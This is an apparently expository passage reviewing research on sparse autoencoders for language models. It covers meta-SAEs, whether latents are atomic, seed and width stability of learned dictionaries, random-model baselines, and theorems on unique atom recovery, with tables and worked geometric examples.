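To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They call the new SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. A meta-SAE learns components that recur across many latents, such as a "dog" direction in the latents for different breeds, rather than across many activations as an ordinary SAE does.

The meta-SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, with one training example per latent. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which an average of four were active on each latent. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions.

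Besides scientists, Germany and famous people, the parts of the Einstein latent include astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby activates meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system activates meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Not all of these are parts of a concept in the usual sense, since a text about Android might mention Californian cities even though they aren't part of what Android is.

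To check whether the decompositions make sense more generally, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

They also found that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often composed of latents from smaller ones.

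### Whether a decomposable latent is a composite

The shared components are real, since the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance, whereas four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. It is less clear whether these components are the model's own indivisible units.

Almost half of the variance is unexplained, and that part may matter most. Subtracting "blue" and "square" from a "blue square" latent should leave nothing, but subtracting "dog" from a labrador latent that has absorbed it would leave a component specific to labradors. If the model represents these two features by perpendicular directions of equal length, each accounts for half of the latent's squared length. A meta-SAE would find the dog component, which many latents share, but miss the labrador component, which only one latent contains.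 If most latents were like this, we would expect a meta-SAE to explain about half of the variance, which is close to the observed 55 per cent.

The Einstein latent could therefore contain an atomic Einstein feature as well as the components it shares with other latents. The latent would not be atomic, but the model would still have a feature for Einstein. To distinguish this from a latent made only of shared components, researchers would need to examine the direction left over after removing those components, for example by testing whether it affects the model's predictions about Einstein.

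Shared components can also arise without composition. In the maths example, a model with a general maths feature and a model without one produced the same split dictionary, so a meta-SAE would find the same shared "maths" direction in both.

The match with smaller dictionaries is similarly ambiguous. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two latents is part of the other. Peng and colleagues interpret the relation in the opposite way, treating latents in small dictionaries as mixtures of those in large ones.

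The five-way test is also easier than it sounds, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Knowing that a latent is related to science would often be enough to pick out Einstein. The test shows that the parts are relevant, but not that they are sufficient. Readable descriptions are generally weak evidence of real units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components frozen at random values also produce interpretable latents, and that some of these SAEs reconstruct activations as well as fully trained ones.

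Even a direction that decomposes perfectly might act as a single unit in the model's later computation. A decoder adds the directions of latents, but later layers can make their effects strengthen or suppress each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures this by removing different subsets of latents and comparing the joint effects on the model's behaviour with the separate ones. The same kind of experiment could be applied to the parts of one latent. If adding the directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous" changed the model's predictions in the same way as adding the Einstein direction, that would be much stronger evidence that the Einstein latent is a composite than the decomposition alone.

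Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They tested the meta-SAE only on GPT-2 Small, which may have fewer specialised features than a larger model.

### Penalising latents that decompose

If shared components come only from sparse training, a different objective should be able to remove them at little cost. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalty for latent $i$ is

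$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close a reconstruction must be to count. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one.

On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. An automated interpretability score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 52 per cent of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. With the strongest penalty, the error rose by 13 to 20 per cent and the latents' firing became more correlated. Levinson suggests that such a strong penalty separates directions that are similar for good reason. On Gemma 2 9B, the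 best setting also improved the interpretability score, but the effects on correlation were small and mixed.

The penalty sometimes produced narrower latents instead of more basic ones. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". The original latent had an interpretability score of 0.73, and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. A latent that is hard to rebuild from others is therefore not necessarily an indivisible unit of the model. Levinson also notes that a latent for Einstein may be worth having even if it can be decomposed.

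### The Atomic Interpretable Unit evaluation

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead define an atomic interpretable unit as one that an explanation uses without breaking it down further, at a level of detail the researcher chooses. "Einstein" could be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers history questions, but not in a study of how it represents nationality. This definition makes atomicity easier to work with, but it doesn't identify a single correct level of detail, so passing the evaluation would not make a dictionary canonical.

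They derive five requirements from the idea that units and concepts should correspond one to one and that people should be able to read the result:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The latents cover all the concepts.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on each input.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs, most of them on models with under 3 billion parameters. They focused especially on dominant latents, which account for the largest average share of total activation. For each sampled latent, a language model wrote a short description and used it to rank three new examples by how strongly they activated the latent. It ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest.

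The difference is small, and it is less consistent in larger models. The most dominant quarter of latents scored lower in 75 per cent of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42 to 50 per cent of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence on duplication is stronger. In the typical SAE, the most dominant latents had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates. A latent's near-duplicates are those whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

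Some of these near-duplicates fire in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. An SAE might have several latents for colour, for example, each representing it in a particular context. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they fired together on only seven. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had a similar effect. After phrases such as "His ultimate", both made "aim" more likely as the next word.

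A meta-SAE could easily miss sharding, a form of composition in which two latents add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction and differ mainly in the encoder, which determines when they fire. A test of atomicity therefore has to examine both a latent's direction and the inputs that activate it. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang analysed for this pattern, about 22 per cent of latent pairs with similar directions fired on largely separate tokens. Separate firing alone does not prove sharding, however, and in about half of the pairs they examined more closely, there was too little evidence to judge how the meanings were related.

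They also looked for composites directly, using 105 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known variables. They correlated each latent's activity with single variables, with the presence of both variables in a pair ("and"), and with the presence of either one ("or"). A "blue square" latent should correlate best with "blue and square". Among the most dominant latents, the average correlation was 0.62 for "or", 0.45 for single variables and 0.14 for "and". The other latents had lower correlations in the same order. Mixed latents in these SAEs were therefore more likely to respond to either of two features than to a specific combination of them. This is closer to what happens when a dictionary is too narrow than to the coloured shapes example. The balance could differ in a language model, where some combinations of features are far more common than others.

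## What changes when the dictionary is retrained

A canonical set of features must be unique as well as complete and atomic. Researchers test uniqueness by training the same kind of SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents met both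 conditions.

The cosine similarities form two groups, one high and one low, so most latents have either a close counterpart or none. Training seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, only slightly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. About 35 per cent of one SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others, and the trend suggests that some never would.

For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent of their latents. In Pythia-160M, the overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents per input, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, had described the experiment in an earlier blog post. In that post, more than 30 per cent of latents in the widest SAEs had no consistent partner, even without a cosine threshold. It also gave the overlap at 32,768 latents as 53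 per cent, not 42, so these figures are approximate.

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues' two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width agreed so well.

Some of the latents that only one run finds are easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could predict with about 87 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the latent. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and fired on characters inside longer words.

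Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a universal list of the model's features. That is a fair description of a single TopK SAE, but the experiment shows less about the model itself. The training loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), and the two SAEs may have stopped at different ones. In the final version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that TopK may make this worse because it switches latents on and off abruptly. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, since activating more latents reduces absorption but increases the disagreement between seeds.

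### How often each latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. Again, only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to each of its latents. This gives each latent a reappearance probability:

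$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

On average, a pair of these SAEs shared about 75 per cent of their latents. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent partly because this matching rule ignores the encoder, but the model, layer and width also differ. Requiring one-to-one matches, instead of allowing several latents to share a match, gave nearly the same result.

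Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In their comparison of SAE types, 52 per cent of the latents in this kind of SAE were stable, 10 per cent were unstable, and the other 38 per cent fell in between.

Unstable latents tend to fire on pieces of words, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

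To test how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers set randomly chosen latents to zero. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely worsened the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones worsened both much more. A single SAE therefore probably contains most of the important directions, but it may lack the one for a particular rare pattern.

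The table compares several types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

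The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. The effect of width is less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. With longer training in the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

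### A region that recurs without its latents

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents keep to a region of activation space that recurs across runs, rather than pointing in unrelated directions each time as noise would. They estimated that the decoder directions of unstable latents effectively use about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable sets of the same size. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also described a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

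This region is still very large. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain about 59 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction, so we should expect some agreement by chance. The stronger evidence is that results from one SAE carry over to another with little loss.

A circle shows how a region can recur when its latents do not. Suppose a model represents the time of year as an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, in a plane with perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

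$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}$$

Three latents 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another exact dictionary. If dates are spread evenly over the year, the two dictionaries also have the same L0 and L1 penalty. Yet each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so no latents would count as shared under the usual rule.

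A wider SAE could instead use one latent for each part of the circle. The table shows the error when the latents are evenly spaced.

| Latents around the circle | Active per point | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 |

Any of these dictionaries can be rotated without changing its error. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so splitting would continue as long as the extra precision was worth an extra latent. A researcher counting latents could report 3, 12 or 24 features for the same circle. The number of circles and the number of dimensions, two, do not depend on the dictionary.

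In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found many such manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces) in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along them, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the manifold.

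They describe two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. A small, fixed group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, like the three latents on the circle, or many latents can each cover one part, which they call tiling. The SAEs they trained did something in between, with more latents than either the shape or a clean tiling would need. When the manifold represented calendar years, many SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year. The digit latents seem to represent a separate property of the year more than parts of a smooth timeline.

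Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained from different seeds may learn different, equally valid coverings of the same manifold. They therefore recommend interpreting groups of latents rather than individual ones. Latents that cover the same manifold need not point in similar directions, so their method groups latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Without labels, it recovered the groups for temperature and colour, as well as an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements.

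The explanation works best for concepts whose values fill a curve. If only seven points on a circle ever occur, one for each day of the week, a dictionary with one latent per point reconstructs them exactly, and rotating its latents around the circle makes the reconstruction worse. That dictionary would be unique among dictionaries with one active latent per input, even though the days form a circle.

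Unstable latents in GPT-2 also don't obviously represent continuous concepts, since there is no smooth path from "Tor" to "wr". Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether latents could instead be unstable because many separate features share too few dimensions. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the space they covered was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

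Rotating the latents within the plane probably can't explain such a low figure, because any direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced latents, which gives a cosine of at least 0.7. The learned latents probably also included parts of features from outside the plane.

In this artificial case, a fixed list of features exists and the SAE fails to find part of it. The researchers recovered some of the missing features by subtracting the other features and grouping the vectors that remained. To do this, they had to know how many features were missing, which nobody knows for a language model. Peng and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover this case, because the atoms are too close together. Seed dependence is therefore consistent with either a continuous concept that has no atoms or atoms too close together for an SAE to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge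 that they have not shown that every unstable latent in a real model has such a cause.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of latents were stable when 64 were active at once, 56 per cent when 128 were, and only 3 per cent when 256 were. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active rarely fired, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so with 256 latents active, sparsity does little to narrow down the possible solutions.

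The researchers then predicted each latent's stability from six of its properties, including how often and how strongly it fires. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random stable latent ranks above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. All six properties together scored 0.869, while firing frequency alone scored 0.610. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, which scored 0.816. It is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

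Latents in crowded regions were more stable across training runs than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. They thought every run would find an isolated direction, but that runs could choose different directions in a crowded region. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that latents in crowded regions were not being matched to the wrong neighbour in another SAE. When the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, crowding no longer predicted how well latents matched.

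Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent. Feature splitting is another possible explanation, since it also produces clusters of similar directions, as in the maths example. If many crowded latents come from splitting, their stability shows that SAEs split features reproducibly, but not that the resulting pieces are atomic.

### More data and other designs

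Training on more varied data makes SAEs agree more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to count the latents that had a close match in the reference.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
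| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The small-data SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not mean that training has settled on particular latents. Each SAE and its reference may also have started from the same random weights, since two of the three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries. If so, agreement between independent runs could be even lower. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed, so comparisons within that collection need similar caution.

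Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, SAEs trained on full and reduced samples will agree. The proof assumes that a single best dictionary exists and that training finds it, so it can't show that a language model has only one best dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

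Two SAEs with identical dictionaries may still represent the same input with different latents. Suppose a dictionary has latents at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, and the activation is a vector of length 1 at 30 degrees. The latents at 0 and 45 degrees can reconstruct it exactly, but so can those at 0 and 90 degrees. Both pairs use two latents, so TopK sparsity does not favour either. The L1 penalty is 1.07 for the first pair and 1.37 for the second, which may be one reason why L1 SAEs are more stable.

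Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations, and that the dictionary and activations both become nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, latents that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the data contain enough different combinations. They then change the TopK SAE in three steps: they allow negative activations, penalise overlap between latents likely to be active together, and use an encoder that refines the activations over several rounds.

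The table shows how well two runs agreed. "Cosine" is the average cosine similarity of paired decoder directions. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Design | Synthetic cosine | Synthetic overlap | Pythia-160M cosine | Pythia-160M overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
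| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all three changes, the SAEs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on Pythia they agree slightly less than ordinary TopK SAEs do. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on Pythia to the training process, since this design also reconstructs the model's activations best. But the synthetic data came from a true dictionary of 4,096 directions, and Pythia's activations may not have one. The same gap would appear if the model's features were continuous, or if they never occurred in enough combinations to be told apart. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations from poor training.

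### Random models and random dictionaries

Stable and interpretable latents are evidence of learned features only if they are harder to obtain from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The latents scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models, and the reconstruction scores were similar. The final version has a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and reports this similarity in many settings but not all.

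A random network can produce readable latents because its activations still depend on the text. The word "tree" produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it even though the network has learned nothing about trees. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reader noted that all three sample latents from the random models responded to single tokens. The reader accepted the result as valid but thought the automated scoring explained part of it. A test that gives a latent a perfect score for responding to one word cannot show whether the model has learned anything more abstract.

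Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many of those that remained had high interpretability scores. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model learned, not only on patterns in the text.

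*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and one of them explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained SAE. The constraint still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned one. Leask and colleagues accepted a cosine of 0.4 as a match in the same model, Gemma 2 2B.

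In a stricter control that kept the decoder completely random, explained variance fell to 58 per cent. The score for editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But a single latent could still detect a labelled concept with an accuracy of 0.70, as well as one in a trained SAE could. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a given concept by chance.

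The same study tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the ones that occurred most often. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs cannot work.

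Stability scores also need a random baseline. The closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given direction, so a similarity above zero means little by itself. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with the score for random dictionaries. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

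A latent can pass all these tests and still not match a feature. In the maths example, every run could learn the same three split latents, and none would have a latent for maths. L1 SAEs were also the most stable type in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. Researchers can find such errors only by changing something other than the seed, such as the dictionary's width or training text.

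## The evidence for a fixed set of atomic features

We can also test whether a model has a fixed list of atomic features by varying an SAE's width and training text. Peng and colleagues predicted what this test would show if a model had such a list, then checked the prediction in two embedding models. Their results are the strongest evidence so far for a fixed list, but they seem to contradict the meta-SAE experiment by Leask and colleagues and Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries.

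### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem starts from the postulate that every vector is a sum of at most $K$ atoms from a list of $M$. In symbols, $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the atoms and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, none of them negative. For the strengths to be recoverable from the vector, the atoms' directions must be spread out enough that, for some constant $\gamma$ above zero,

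$$\|A v\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

If two different lists of strengths, each using at most $K$ atoms, gave the same vector, their difference $v$ would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries and $Av$ would be zero, which the condition rules out. A dictionary of coloured shapes breaks the condition if two of its latents can be active at once. "Blue square" and "red circle" add up to the same vector as "blue circle" and "red square", so one cannot tell from the sum which pair was active.

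The theorem also relies on the richness assumption, that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together at freely varying strengths. For two atoms, this means that the ratio between their strengths takes infinitely many values. Now take any other dictionary that meets the same spacing condition and rebuilds every vector exactly, with $M'$ entries and at most $K'$ active at once. Then

$$K' \ge K, \qquad M' < M \;\Rightarrow\; K' \ge 2K, \qquad (M',K') = (M,K) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the same entries}$$

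A smaller exact dictionary therefore needs at least twice as many active entries on some input. When $K$ is 1, every vector points along a single atom. A dictionary with fewer entries than atoms has no entry along at least one atom, so it must combine two or more entries to represent that atom. For larger $K$, the proof links each atom to the entries that rebuild it. If $K'$ is below $2K$, each atom can be assigned its own entry, so the dictionary has at least as many entries as there are atoms.

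Peng and colleagues show that, for almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs a much larger $K'$, at least $1 + (d-1)(M-M')/M$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 per cent fewer entries than there are atoms would need at least 309 active entries on some input.

Peng and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a separate theory. It gives conditions under which each vector has only one sparse description in terms of atoms, and conditions under which an SAE with threshold activations can identify those atoms. Nobody can test the uniqueness theorem directly on a language model, because no SAE reconstructs a model's vectors exactly and $M$ is unknown.

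### The recovery principle

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. As such a dictionary grows, it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

A case with two atoms per text shows why. Texts about tennis in England fill a wedge in the plane spanned by the tennis and England atoms. To rebuild them well with two active latents, a dictionary must have a pair of latents that spans nearly the same plane. Rebuilding texts about tennis in France takes a pair for a second plane, which meets the first in a line along the tennis direction. If the two pairs had no latent in common, their planes would meet only at the origin, because the theorem also requires the dictionary's latents to be spread out. The pairs must therefore share a latent that points along the tennis direction. The hard part of the proof is ruling out dictionaries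 that use many pairs, each covering a small part of one plane.

To state the principle exactly, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain the $i$-th most common atom. Let $T(m) = p_{m+1} + \dots + p_M$ be the combined frequency of all atoms after the first $m$. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that one latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses at most $K$ latents per input, that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that each atom often occurs without any particular other atom. Strengths must again vary freely.

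Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that $p_i = c/i^2$. The sum $T(m)$ is then about $c/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. For 131,072 latents and $C = 1$, this guarantees about 362 atoms. Quadrupling the width only doubles that number. For a general exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. At the same width, this gives about 51 atoms when $\alpha$ is 1.5 and about 2,580 when it is 3, again up to a constant.

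The constant in the proof exceeds $10^{3000}$ when $K$ is 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing in practice unless the dictionary has room for nearly every atom. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, but their simulations suggest that real training does far better. They built artificial data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms per input, and trained TopK SAEs with eight active latents. In one typical setting, about 94 to 96 per cent of the latents at each width fired on much the same inputs as a latent in every larger SAE.

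These SAEs could activate only eight latents. Plascencia's SAEs, which failed on data with a similar number of features per input, activated at least 75 on average. This difference suggests that recovery depends on matching the number of active latents to the number of features present.

### Latents that persist as the dictionary grows

The recovery principle implies that many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on vectors from Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors for each model, doubling the width at each step from 512 to 131,072. They raised the number of active latents (L0) from 32 to 64 and then to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

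They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each larger dictionary. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 per cent of Gemini's latents and 69.4 per cent of Nemotron's persisted through all five larger widths. As a control, they retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with an L0 of 128 and compared them with the same larger dictionaries.

| Width (original L0) | Gemini, original L0 | Gemini, L0 of 128 | Nemotron, original L0 | Nemotron, L0 of 128 |
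|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 (32) | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is too lenient to rule out splitting. In the maths example, the broad latent has a cosine of 0.82 with each of the three narrow latents that replace it, so it would count as persistent despite having split. Continuous features could also pass, since four latents spaced evenly around a circle are enough to match any direction in its plane at that threshold.

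The researchers therefore also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, with the same threshold of 0.7. This test is harder to pass after a split. In the maths example, each narrow latent fires on a third of the broad latent's texts, so the correlation is at most 0.58. At a width of 4,096, 59.7 per cent of Gemini's latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron's persisted. Most latents at this width had therefore not split into several equal parts by the time the dictionary was 32 times as wide. Absorption may still have affected them, since a latent that loses almost half of its cases can keep a correlation of about 0.7.

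Some latents fail to persist because training is random, even when the width stays the same. Two Gemini SAEs with 4,096 latents each, trained with different seeds, shared 87 per cent of their latents, while 73 per cent persisted in all larger dictionaries. At 32,768 latents, the figures were 54 and 48 per cent. Changing the width therefore disrupted the latents only a little more than changing the seed did.

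More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons. This is weaker support than it looks, because common latents get more training examples and would probably settle sooner under any theory.

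The wider dictionaries also kept about as many frequently active latents as the narrow ones and added a longer tail of rare latents. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues used k-means, the clusters became smaller as their number grew. K-means assigns each text to exactly one cluster, whereas an SAE can activate a broad latent and a more specific one on the same text.

### Different texts and different models

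An atom should also appear in SAEs trained on different texts, if it is common in both. Peng and colleagues split their datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and separately into two random groups. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four groups and on the full collection. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents matched across pairs of these SAEs. Latents common in both sets of texts were the most likely to match.

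For comparison, they computed principal components, the perpendicular directions along which each set of vectors varies most. At most 15 per cent of these matched between datasets, and typically only 1 per cent did. The SAEs therefore did not agree merely because the texts had similar overall statistics. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular to one another and a small change in the mix of topics can alter many of them at once.

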